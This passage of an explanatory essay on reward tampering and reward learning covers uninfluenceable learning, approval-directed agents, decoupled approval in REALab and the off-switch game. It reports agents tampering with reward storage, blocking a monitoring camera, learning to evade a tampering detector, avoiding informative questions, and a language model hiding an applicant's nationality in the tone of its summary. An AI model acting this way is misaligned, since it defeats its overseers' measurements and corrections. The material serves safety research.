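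Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The agent also makes the same predictions about what it will observe. Since the agent's score depends only on the average reward function, the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

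This equivalence doesn't make the manipulation harmless. For the child who considers all four pairs of answers equally likely, one equivalent uninfluenceable process assigns these goals:

| What the parents would say | Goal |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1½ × banker − ½ × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1½ × doctor − ½ × banker |
| Different answers | ½ × banker + ½ × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third goals is then the banker reward function, as in the original process. The goal now depends only on facts about the parents, but it is a strange reading of their wishes, because two parents who both recommend banking probably don't want to penalise success as a doctor.

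Uninfluenceability therefore guarantees that the agent's goal depends on facts it can't change, but not that these are the right facts. A process that learns what the user wants and then adopts the opposite would also be uninfluenceable, as would one that never learns. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile, and which therefore has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

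### Learning the intended reward directly

The smiling example depends on whether a smile is evidence about the goal or part of the goal. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish the two, because it puts everything the agent sees into one history. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams separate the states of the world, which the reward function scores, from the data the user provides, from which the agent learns what the reward function should be.

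Armstrong finds in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* that the two approaches nearly coincide when the learning process is uninfluenceable. In one, the environment and the rule η determine what the agent observes and what its goal is. In the other, the environment and the user's own reward function determine these. The approaches divide the information differently within each pair, but in both the agent learns its goal from something its actions can't change.

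Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such an agent. The first is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself, although it never observes that function. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate function and uses Bayes' rule to update them from the user's answers, corrections or other behaviour. When it plans, it accounts for what it will have learned by each later step.

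An agent that asks the user what the goal is can't tamper with the intended reward function, which is a fact about the user, but it could still try to influence the user's answers. Everitt and colleagues rule out most reasons to do this by reusing their assumptions from current-reward optimisation: the answers are private, they reveal nothing about how the world will develop, and the rewards don't depend on them. The first assumption fails if a user tells the assistant that money is tight and then cancels a subscription. The third fails if the agent gets a point whenever the user says yes.

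Every path in the diagram from an answer to a reward then runs through the agent's later actions. As with Mr Jones and the weather forecast, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the answers is to make them more informative, in this case about the intended reward function.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to the user tile as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent crossed that tile only because it lay on the shortest route to the rocks. If the board also had a source of corrections that the direct learner knew was untrustworthy, the learner would not change its estimate of the goal based on that source.

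The designer has to tell the agent which evidence to trust by specifying a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each possible answer under each possible goal. The agent can't learn this function from experience, because it never observes the intended reward and so can't check which answers go with which goals. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal. But this assumption describes an undisturbed user, and a user the agent has influenced may behave quite differently.

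In Shah's example, a correct likelihood function would account for heroin making people look ecstatic whether or not they wanted it. The look would then be no evidence about the goal, and an agent that started out 50 percent sure the person wanted heroin would stay at 50 percent. If the designer instead assumed that an ecstatic look is nine times as likely from someone who wanted the drug, the agent still wouldn't give the drug just to change its goal, because under its own model it expects no change in its estimate on average. But if it gave someone the drug for any other reason and saw the look, it would become 90 percent sure that they had wanted it.

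A wrong likelihood function can also cause the agent to ignore a genuine correction, because the agent doesn't learn from a correction it judges to carry no information about the goal. Ignoring a correction is useful when the correction is a mistake, but dangerous when the agent has misjudged the user.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of direct learning to language-model assistants. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a household planning benchmark, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained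 specifically to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

The likelihood function here is another language model playing the user. The researchers made it different from the simulated user in the test so that the assistant would have to work with an imperfect model of the user. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn a goal this way in ordinary language. But the simulated user's intention was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the assistant would do if it could change the user's mind.

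### Learning what the user would have said

The second design avoids having to interpret a user whom the agent may have influenced. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions about a message in an envelope:

1. Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.
3. Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.

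The first instruction gives an uninfluenceable process, because the agent can't change what is already written. The second gives a riggable process, because the agent can write its own message. The third also gives an uninfluenceable process. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would have been there otherwise.

The same construction works for any learning process. The designer chooses a fixed safe policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. For each possible environment, the probability of a reward function is

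P(R | η_safe, μ) = Σ_h P(h | safe policy, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual behaviour doesn't appear in this formula. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states of the world it would lead to. It then works out which reward functions would have been in force under the safe policy and uses them to score the predicted states.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would have favoured diamonds under that policy, so it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, as in their analysis of current-reward optimisation. They show that, under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its implemented reward function is to make that function more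 informative about what it would have been under the safe policy.

The designer no longer has to specify how answers relate to an unobservable goal. The agent can learn how the user responds to events and use this to predict how they would respond under the safe policy, provided the user responds the same way in real and hypothetical cases. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

The counterfactual design can also lead an assistant to ignore a correction. Suppose the assistant cancels the home insurance to save money, and the user finds out and tells it never to do that again. If the assistant had followed a safe policy of only sorting the mail, it would not have cancelled the insurance, and the user would not have given the instruction. The assistant may therefore disregard the instruction.

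If the safe policy is to do nothing, the design is also close to the natural-shifts objective that Carroll and colleagues considered, and has the same weakness.

### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design on a small gridworld version of the parent example. A robot starts with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. Money is one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the robot visits tells it which function is correct. If it visits neither, its score is the average of the two functions.

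The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this rule unchanged, with a counterfactual agent whose safe policy was to walk to the mother. The counterfactual agent's goal was therefore always what the mother would say, which the researchers treated as the correct goal for both agents. They trained each agent with Q-learning 1,000 times in each of four situations.

| What the robot believes | Standard agent's policy | Its own estimate of its reward | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
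|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first situation, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but her answer counts only if the agent hears it, so it takes four extra steps to ask her. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which is better under both reward functions.

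The second situation is worse. The standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with a reward of at most 0.7. If it asks nobody, half of its goal remains the banker function, so taking the money is worth 4.9. It avoids asking because it knows the answer would lower its reward. A rule that made the weekly assistant's goal depend on the user's answer would give it the same reason not to ask about anything that could make its work harder.

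In the third situation, the learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The robot can't expect one parent to give a better answer than the other, so it asks the father, who is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, asking him earns only −0.3 by the correct function. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and does about twice as well. In the last situation, the process is already uninfluenceable, and the two agents learn the same policy.

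The experiment assumes that the mother is the right person to ask. If the researchers had chosen a safe policy that led to the father, the counterfactual agent would have followed him just as reliably.

### The incentive to extract information

Direct learners and counterfactual agents both still have a reason to make the user's answers more informative. Designers usually want this, because it leads the agent to ask clear questions early. An agent that expects to learn more about its goal can also plan for several possibilities at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the same incentive could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

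Suppose the user has one of two goals, equally likely, and the assistant receives a reward of 10 for serving the right one and nothing for serving the wrong one. If it guesses, its expected reward is 5. If it interrogates the user to learn the goal, it receives 10 minus whatever the reward function subtracts for the user's distress. Interrogation therefore gives a higher expected reward than guessing if both candidate reward functions subtract less than 5. If the designer left distress out of both, the assistant would interrogate the user for any gain in reward, however small.

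Uninfluenceability doesn't help here, because the interrogation only speeds up learning about the goal and doesn't change it. The same applies to reading the user's diary or waking them at night with questions. Whether the agent does these things depends on which harms the candidate reward functions already penalize, and what counts as harm is part of what the agent was supposed to learn by asking.

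Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design. The agent would learn its goal from the user but plan as if nobody would change the way it learns, so it would have no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning began to cause trouble, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would stop seeking answers.

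On its own, uninfluenceable learning makes it hard for designers to change the learning process later. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal before the agent starts. Even the instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "parent" and "asking" that the agent can apply. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

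## Asking the user to approve each action first

An agent can also ask about a single action before taking it. The weekly assistant might write, "I plan to cancel the home insurance to save money. How good an idea is that, from 0 to 1?" Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, call this human-in-the-loop approval. It has four steps:

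1. The agent sends the user a description of the action it proposes.
2. The user gives the action a score.
3. The agent takes the action. In a stricter version, it does nothing if the score is too low.
4. The learning procedure makes actions with high scores more likely.

Suppose an action changes every number in the ratings file. The user scored the action before it happened, so the change can't raise that action's own score. But it can raise the scores of later actions, so an agent that cares about those scores still has an incentive to tamper.

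### One action scored three ways

Suppose the assistant can either do its ordinary work or "tidy" the ratings spreadsheet. As a side effect, tidying adds 0.4 to every answer the user gives from then on. The user would give ordinary work a 1.0. They don't notice the side effect, so they would give tidying a 0.7.

| When the user gives the score | What the agent maximises | Honest work | Tampering |
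|---|---|---|---|
| After the action | The score for this action | 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
| Before the action | The score for this action | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Before the action | This score plus one later score | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 |

If the user answers after the agent acts, the agent scores higher by tampering. Asking first removes this incentive if the agent maximizes only its score on that answer. But if it maximizes its total score, it still gains from tampering whenever at least one later question remains, because tampering lowers its current score by 0.3 and raises each later score by 0.4. With ten later questions, the agent would end up 3.7 points ahead.

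Asking first therefore has to be combined with myopic optimisation, in which the agent chooses each action for that action's score and ignores its effect on later scores. Myopic optimisation isn't enough alone either, since the agent still tampers if the user scores the action after the agent has taken it. The stricter version of the scheme, in which the user blocks only actions that score below 0.5, wouldn't help much here because the user would let the tidying through.

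In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use causal influence diagrams to analyse a myopic agent, which chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus the user's approval of that action. They prove that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later reward or approval. A standard agent may have an instrumental goal to influence all of them.

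Another test used a gridworld with two blocks and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The designers want one block in the hole, but an agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can then push both in and score twice. The myopic agent, whose approval came from a policy that did the task as intended, put one block in the hole. Agents that added up rewards over a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera.

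When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. In a real task, a designer who couldn't recognise the cheating would have trouble finding such a horizon.

### Approval that already looks ahead

With ordinary ratings, a myopic assistant would never reorganise its user's files, because doing so gets a rating of 4 this week and the benefits come later. Approval feedback avoids this problem because the user considers an action's long-term consequences when scoring it. A user who expects the reorganisation to make many later weeks better can give it a high score now.

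Uesato and colleagues write the user's approval of action a in state s as δ(s, a). They require only that δ(s, a₁) is higher than δ(s, a₂) whenever the user prefers a₁ to a₂, so the user doesn't have to estimate the total reward that will follow. A myopic agent that learns these scores will take the action the user likes best. That action is also the best in the long run only if the user knows the environment well enough to foresee what follows from each choice.

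Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, an agent called Arthur estimates how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't normally rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also estimate how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought, even when Hugh wouldn't have that much time.

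Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder, Arthur won't play it. A companion essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, defines the value of an action as how good the human operator would consider it "upon reflection". A formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

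*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) compares this proposal with current-reward optimisation, following the researcher Abram Demski. A current-reward agent gains nothing by replacing its reward function. Similarly, an agent that scores its plans by its user's present judgement gains nothing by planning to brainwash the user, who would object to the plan now. This depends on the user recognising the plan as brainwashing.

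How the user assigns scores also matters. Christiano imagines that Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. Hugh could prevent this by penalising unnecessary caution only slightly. If he gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, Arthur expects about 0.995 for the detour and takes it. Hugh could also give Arthur a low score for crossing without knowing that the bridge is safe, even if it turns out to be.

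### A decision process with queries

REALab, the simulated world in which an agent can push the blocks that store its reward, comes with a formal model called the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. It extends the ordinary decision process by letting the agent ask questions. Kumar and colleagues write it as

⟨S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c⟩.

S and A are the possible states and actions, K the possible queries, and D the possible answers. The initial state comes from p, and f gives the probability of each next state. The true reward function is r, γ is the discount factor, and c is the corruption function. At each time t:

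1. The agent sees the state S_t, takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t.
2. The user's true answer is D_(t+1) = δ(S_t, K_t).
3. The world moves to a new state S_(t+1), which depends on the action.
4. The agent receives the answer c(S_(t+1), K_t, D_(t+1)).

The feedback function δ isn't in the list because the agent's designer chooses it. The answer could be a rating, a demonstration of what to do, or approval of an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action the agent has taken and the answer is its reward. The weekly assistant could ask any question in ordinary language, including questions about actions it hasn't taken.

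In the last step, the corruption depends on the state *after* the action, so an agent that asks about the action it is taking can get an answer that the action has already corrupted. Human-in-the-loop approval avoids this because the agent gets the answer before the action changes the state.

Unlike the designer of a direct learner, the designer here doesn't have to specify how likely each answer is under each goal, but looks for a learning method that works for a whole class of corruption functions. The class can't include every function, since Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that unrestricted corruption makes the task hopeless. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer given in the same state:

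c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.

The amount c_s can depend on the agent's past actions, because they affect the state, but it can't depend on what the agent asks. Tidying the spreadsheet fits this assumption because it adds 0.4 whichever action the user is judging.

### Taking one action and asking about another

Waiting for an answer before every action would make most agents very slow. Decoupled approval is meant to keep the benefit of asking without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the user about the other, and the user can answer later. The learning procedure adjusts only the probability of the action the user was asked about.

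Suppose the assistant currently chooses honest work and tampering equally often. Its possible scores are:

| Action taken | Score when asking about honest work | Score when asking about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Tampering | 1.4 | 1.1 |

An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken receives a score of 1.0 for honest work and 1.1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, all four combinations of action taken and action asked about are equally common. Questions about honest work average 1.2 and questions about tampering average 0.9. Tampering has raised both averages by 0.2, so the user's original preference of 0.3 for honest work remains.

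The 2017 work on corrupt reward also used decoupled feedback, but its agent could receive feedback about a randomly chosen state. With decoupled approval, the agent asks the user only about the current state, so the user's effort goes into situations the agent encounters.

Decoupled approval affects what the agent learns to do later, but it doesn't let the user stop a bad action beforehand, as the human-in-the-loop scheme does. For example, the assistant may already have cancelled the user's insurance while it was asking about something else.

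### Why the corruption cancels

A policy-gradient method adjusts the numbers θ that determine the policy π_θ. For any action k in state s, the quantity ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. The method moves θ in that direction by an amount proportional to the feedback, so a high score makes the action more likely. The decoupled version repeats these steps:

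1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from π_θ.
3. Take action a, and ask the user about k.
4. Observe the next state s′ and receive the possibly corrupted score d.
5. Replace θ with θ + α × d × ∇ log π_θ(k | s), where α sets the size of the update.

Using the same action for a and k would turn this back into ordinary learning from approval.

To see what the corruption does on average, replace the score d with the true approval plus the corruption, δ(s, k) + c_s′. The expected update, leaving out α, is

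E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_s′ × ∇ log π_θ(k | s)].

The first term is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. In the second term, the corruption depends on s′, which depends on the action a but not on the query k. Since the agent drew a and k independently, the second term splits into a product:

E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)].

The second factor is always zero. Written out, it is

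Σ_k π_θ(k | s) × ∇ log π_θ(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the queries add up to 1 whatever θ is. The corruption therefore drops out, however large it is. If k were the same action as a, the product wouldn't split, because tampering would be the action that caused the corruption and also the one that got the credit.

The user doesn't have to recognise tampering for the approval step to work. Uesato and colleagues consider this important because people are unlikely to anticipate every form of tampering.

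The result applies to the average update. A single update can still favour tampering, for example when the assistant tampers, asks about tampering and receives a 1.1, but over many updates the 1.4s for honest work offset this. Large corruption also makes updates noisier, so learning may take longer. A correct average update doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, which is hard to guarantee even with honest feedback.

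### A correlation that brings tampering back

Independent draws are not enough for some learning methods. Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning and tested it in a world with two actions. The user rates the good action 1 and the corrupting action 0, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the next rating.

Without a further correction, the learner valued the corrupting action more highly on almost every step. At any one moment its action and its query were independent, but both came from a policy that changed during training. When the policy favoured the corrupting action, the agent often took that action and often asked about it, so most of its questions about it came when the scores were inflated.

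The correction makes each update larger when the query was unlikely, so that every action's estimate moves at the same average rate. The researchers ran each method 100 times from random starting values. With the correction, the agent favoured the good action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 percent of runs. Without it, this happened in 15 percent of runs, and without decoupling it happened in none. The decoupled policy-gradient method, which doesn't need the correction, reached the same level in 95 percent of runs.

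Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. In every world, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80 percent of what its approver would have earned. The same agent without decoupling reached that threshold in 35 percent of the worlds.

### The Unlock Door experiment

The largest tests, run in REALab in 2020, used neural networks that saw a 3D room from the agent's viewpoint. In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around the room. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

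The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. For comparison, they trained one agent with secure access to the true reward. They then used that agent's value estimates, in place of a person, to approve the other agents' actions. These estimates didn't penalise tampering.

| Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
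|---|---|---|
| Secure reward (comparison) | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so tampering at this rate does not indicate an incentive. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered at exactly the same rate, and decoupled Q-learning did so somewhat more often. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with neural networks.

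The results are averages over two training runs per method, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except with standard learning, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. The difference between 78 and 84 percent therefore doesn't show that the detector made tampering more common.

Plain approval removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Agents trained this way collected apples and tampered only when their route brought them close to the blocks. They had no reason to seek out the blocks, because a myopic agent doesn't give up approval now for a chance to tamper later. Better feedback may also explain part of the improvement. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task, while the standard agent had to work out the long-term value of its actions from single rewards.

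The researchers trained the detector, another neural network, on labelled examples of tampering. Its output reduced the agent's reward, and the episode ended if the estimated probability of tampering was above 50 percent. The detector caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it eventually learned to tamper undetected, and did so in 46 percent of episodes. A designer who looked only at the detector's output could have concluded that the penalty was working. Uesato and colleagues suggest using detectors to help decide whether to deploy an agent, and combining any penalty with a learning method that doesn't reward the tampering the detector misses.

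In another REALab task, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. This time, the researchers trained the approving network to avoid tampering. Every approval-based agent then tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68 percent for standard learning. When the approver ignored tampering, its own policy often tampered on this task, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling can stop an agent from gaining by tampering, but it doesn't help when the approver recommends an action that happens to tamper.

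REALab may also be an easy test of decoupled approval. Kumar and colleagues note that moving the blocks can shift the feedback by a constant, but can't permanently raise it for particular actions only. This is close to the assumption in the proof, though Uesato and colleagues don't think REALab satisfies it exactly. The agents could also do their tasks without noticing the blocks, and in some experiments the researchers had to move the blocks closer before the agents discovered tampering. An assistant can't avoid its user like this. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider success in REALab incomplete evidence, though they regard failure there as a strong warning.

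### Approval the agent can talk up

The proofs about decoupled approval assume that the user's uncorrupted approval is accurate. Christiano argues that approval-directed agents cope fairly well with some mistakes. If the user rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes a careless worker, which the user can notice and correct. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might work against its user and hide the problem.

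This argument is less reassuring if the agent can find actions that its user overrates. A user who cares about low bills may approve of cancelling the home insurance without thinking about fire. Asking first doesn't prevent this, and it gives the agent another way to influence the score, because the agent has to describe an action before the user can judge it. If a flattering description adds 0.4 to the score of the tampering action in the earlier example, the score returns to 1.1 before the agent acts.

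The theorem of Farquhar and colleagues leaves open the possibility that the agent still has an instrumental goal to influence its current approval. They accept that their method can't prevent a single misleading step and must be combined with other ways of improving the user's judgement. Letting the agent explain its action before the user scores it may help an honest agent, but they warn that it can also make such misleading steps more likely.

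### Actions that raise only their own score

Uesato and colleagues believe the assumption that corruption is the same for every question is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. For example, the assistant might send its user an article praising assistants that send articles.

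In the earlier example, suppose tampering adds 0.4 only to answers about tampering. If the assistant tampers with probability p, its questions about honest work always score 1.0, while its questions about tampering score on average

0.7 + 0.4p.

This is more than 1.0 only if p is above 0.75. An assistant that rarely tampers will therefore learn to tamper less, while one that already tampers most of the time will learn to do it more. With a boost of 3 instead of 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.1. This fits the researchers' suggestion that weaker assumptions may be enough if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, though they leave a proof to later work. The threshold also makes the agent's behaviour at the start of training important.

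Some departures from the assumption are harmless. Suppose tampering replaces the next answer with a perfect score, whatever the question was. The two kinds of question get the same score when the assistant has just tampered, but honest work scores 0.3 higher when it hasn't. The average difference is 0.3 × (1 − p), which still favours honest work. If one act of tampering replaced all later answers, the assistant could learn nothing more from them.

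### Judging an action that nobody has taken

Decoupled approval asks users about actions whose results they won't see. A user may easily judge whether the assistant should book a particular flight, but find it harder to judge one of the mouse movements involved in booking it. Uesato and colleagues expect larger actions, such as choosing where a robot should go, to be easier to judge than motor commands.

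Showing the user what the action would lead to seems an obvious improvement. But the more the score depends on actual results, the more the agent can gain by influencing those results. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the user arrives at the score | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Limits the agent to plans the user could carry out |
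| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may make the action look more useful than it is |
| Relies on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee successful cheating and give it a high score |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may steer the user into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulator |
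| Waits for the real outcome | Has the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that directly predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, because judging a plan is easier than producing one.

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how scoring an action by its results can go wrong. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, which predicted the correct decision perfectly in the training data. A frozen model then decided on the loan from the rewritten text, and the quality of its decision determined the first model's score. They consider this way of scoring conceptually related to decoupled approval. The first model couldn't coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

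An agent that relies on the user's prediction won't learn good plans that the user can't recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players initially took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would be unlikely to produce such a move. In 2025 they didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, and saw it mainly as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

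### After training, and around it

The proofs for decoupled approval describe how training changes the policy, but they don't establish what a neural network will do in situations it didn't encounter in training. If safeguards make tampering impossible during training, the agent gets no feedback on it, and Uesato and colleagues leave open whether it could still have an incentive to tamper later. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that myopic training stops rewarding multi-step plans to cheat but can't guarantee that the agent won't pursue one for some other reason.

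A designer can also undo a learner's myopia by accident. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, copying the best performers brought back the incentive, more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement. A second learning process that adjusted the myopic learner to increase its total reward over several steps had the same effect, but the effect disappeared when that process counted only one step. A company whose assistants asked for approval before every action might therefore bring back the incentive to influence users' later answers if it tuned the assistants to maximise their total approval over a month.

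### The cost of asking

If the weekly assistant takes 200 actions a day and its user spends 15 seconds on each question, approval takes 50 minutes a day. Training can need far more answers. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a question at each one, which would take a person nearly 16 years at five seconds per answer. Many of the agents stopped improving much earlier. Uesato and colleagues also point to other approval-based methods that learned a bowling video game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

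A designer can reduce the user's work by training a model to predict the user's answers. *Act-based approval-directed agents* considers this unavoidable for an agent that plans, because a useful one might evaluate billions or trillions of plans. But the agent then seeks the model's approval, so it can exploit any difference between the model and the user. The model may also be limited to the user's knowledge, in which case it can't judge a plan that relies on a scientific concept the agent has just invented.

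Asking about larger actions also saves time. Instead of answering hundreds of questions about individual payments, the user could answer one about whether the assistant should manage the household accounts for a month. But that one approved action could include editing the ratings file, misleading the user and hiding both. A myopic agent would have no reason to avoid any of this if it made the proposal look better. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each action as large as the user can judge accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. They warn that for a very capable agent this may require very short actions, and nobody knows how short.

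## When an agent would choose to ask

A designer could let the agent decide when to ask for approval instead of requiring it for every action. The agent would then ask only when it expected the answer to be worth the trouble.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple version of this choice. A robot has one action in mind, and it has three options:

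- It can act at once, in a way that gives the user no chance to stop it.
- It can tell the user what it plans and wait. The user then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

The action is worth U to the user, and switching off is worth 0. The user knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the user.

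### What an answer is worth

A rational user lets the robot go ahead only if U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without asking, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from asking is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be smaller than E[U] or 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, the gain is greater than zero, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

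Suppose the weekly assistant is thinking of cancelling a gym membership its user hasn't used for months. There is a 60 percent chance that the user has given up on the gym, in which case cancelling is worth 3. Otherwise the user means to go back, and cancelling is worth −2. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0.

If the assistant asks, the user stops it in the bad case, so asking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

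Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because they misread the message. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e,

which is more than 1.0 only while e is below about 0.31. If the interruption also costs the user c, the assistant asks only when c is less than 0.8 − 2.6e. With an error rate of 10 percent, it will accept a cost of up to 0.54.

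The assistant's confidence matters just as much:

| Chance that cancelling is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | Asking pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |

An assistant that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and if the user ever makes mistakes, it does worse by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that not asking is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

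They also worked out the gain for a user who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the user lets the robot go ahead, and suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from asking is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction),

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction means that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, like lightning strikes. The first is larger when the robot is less certain and when the user's answer depends more closely on U.

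A robot that ignores good evidence about its user makes worse choices, so a designer has reason not to make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Wanting an honest answer

The robot in this game benefits from asking because its objective is U and the answer is evidence about U. An agent scored by the answer itself has a different incentive.

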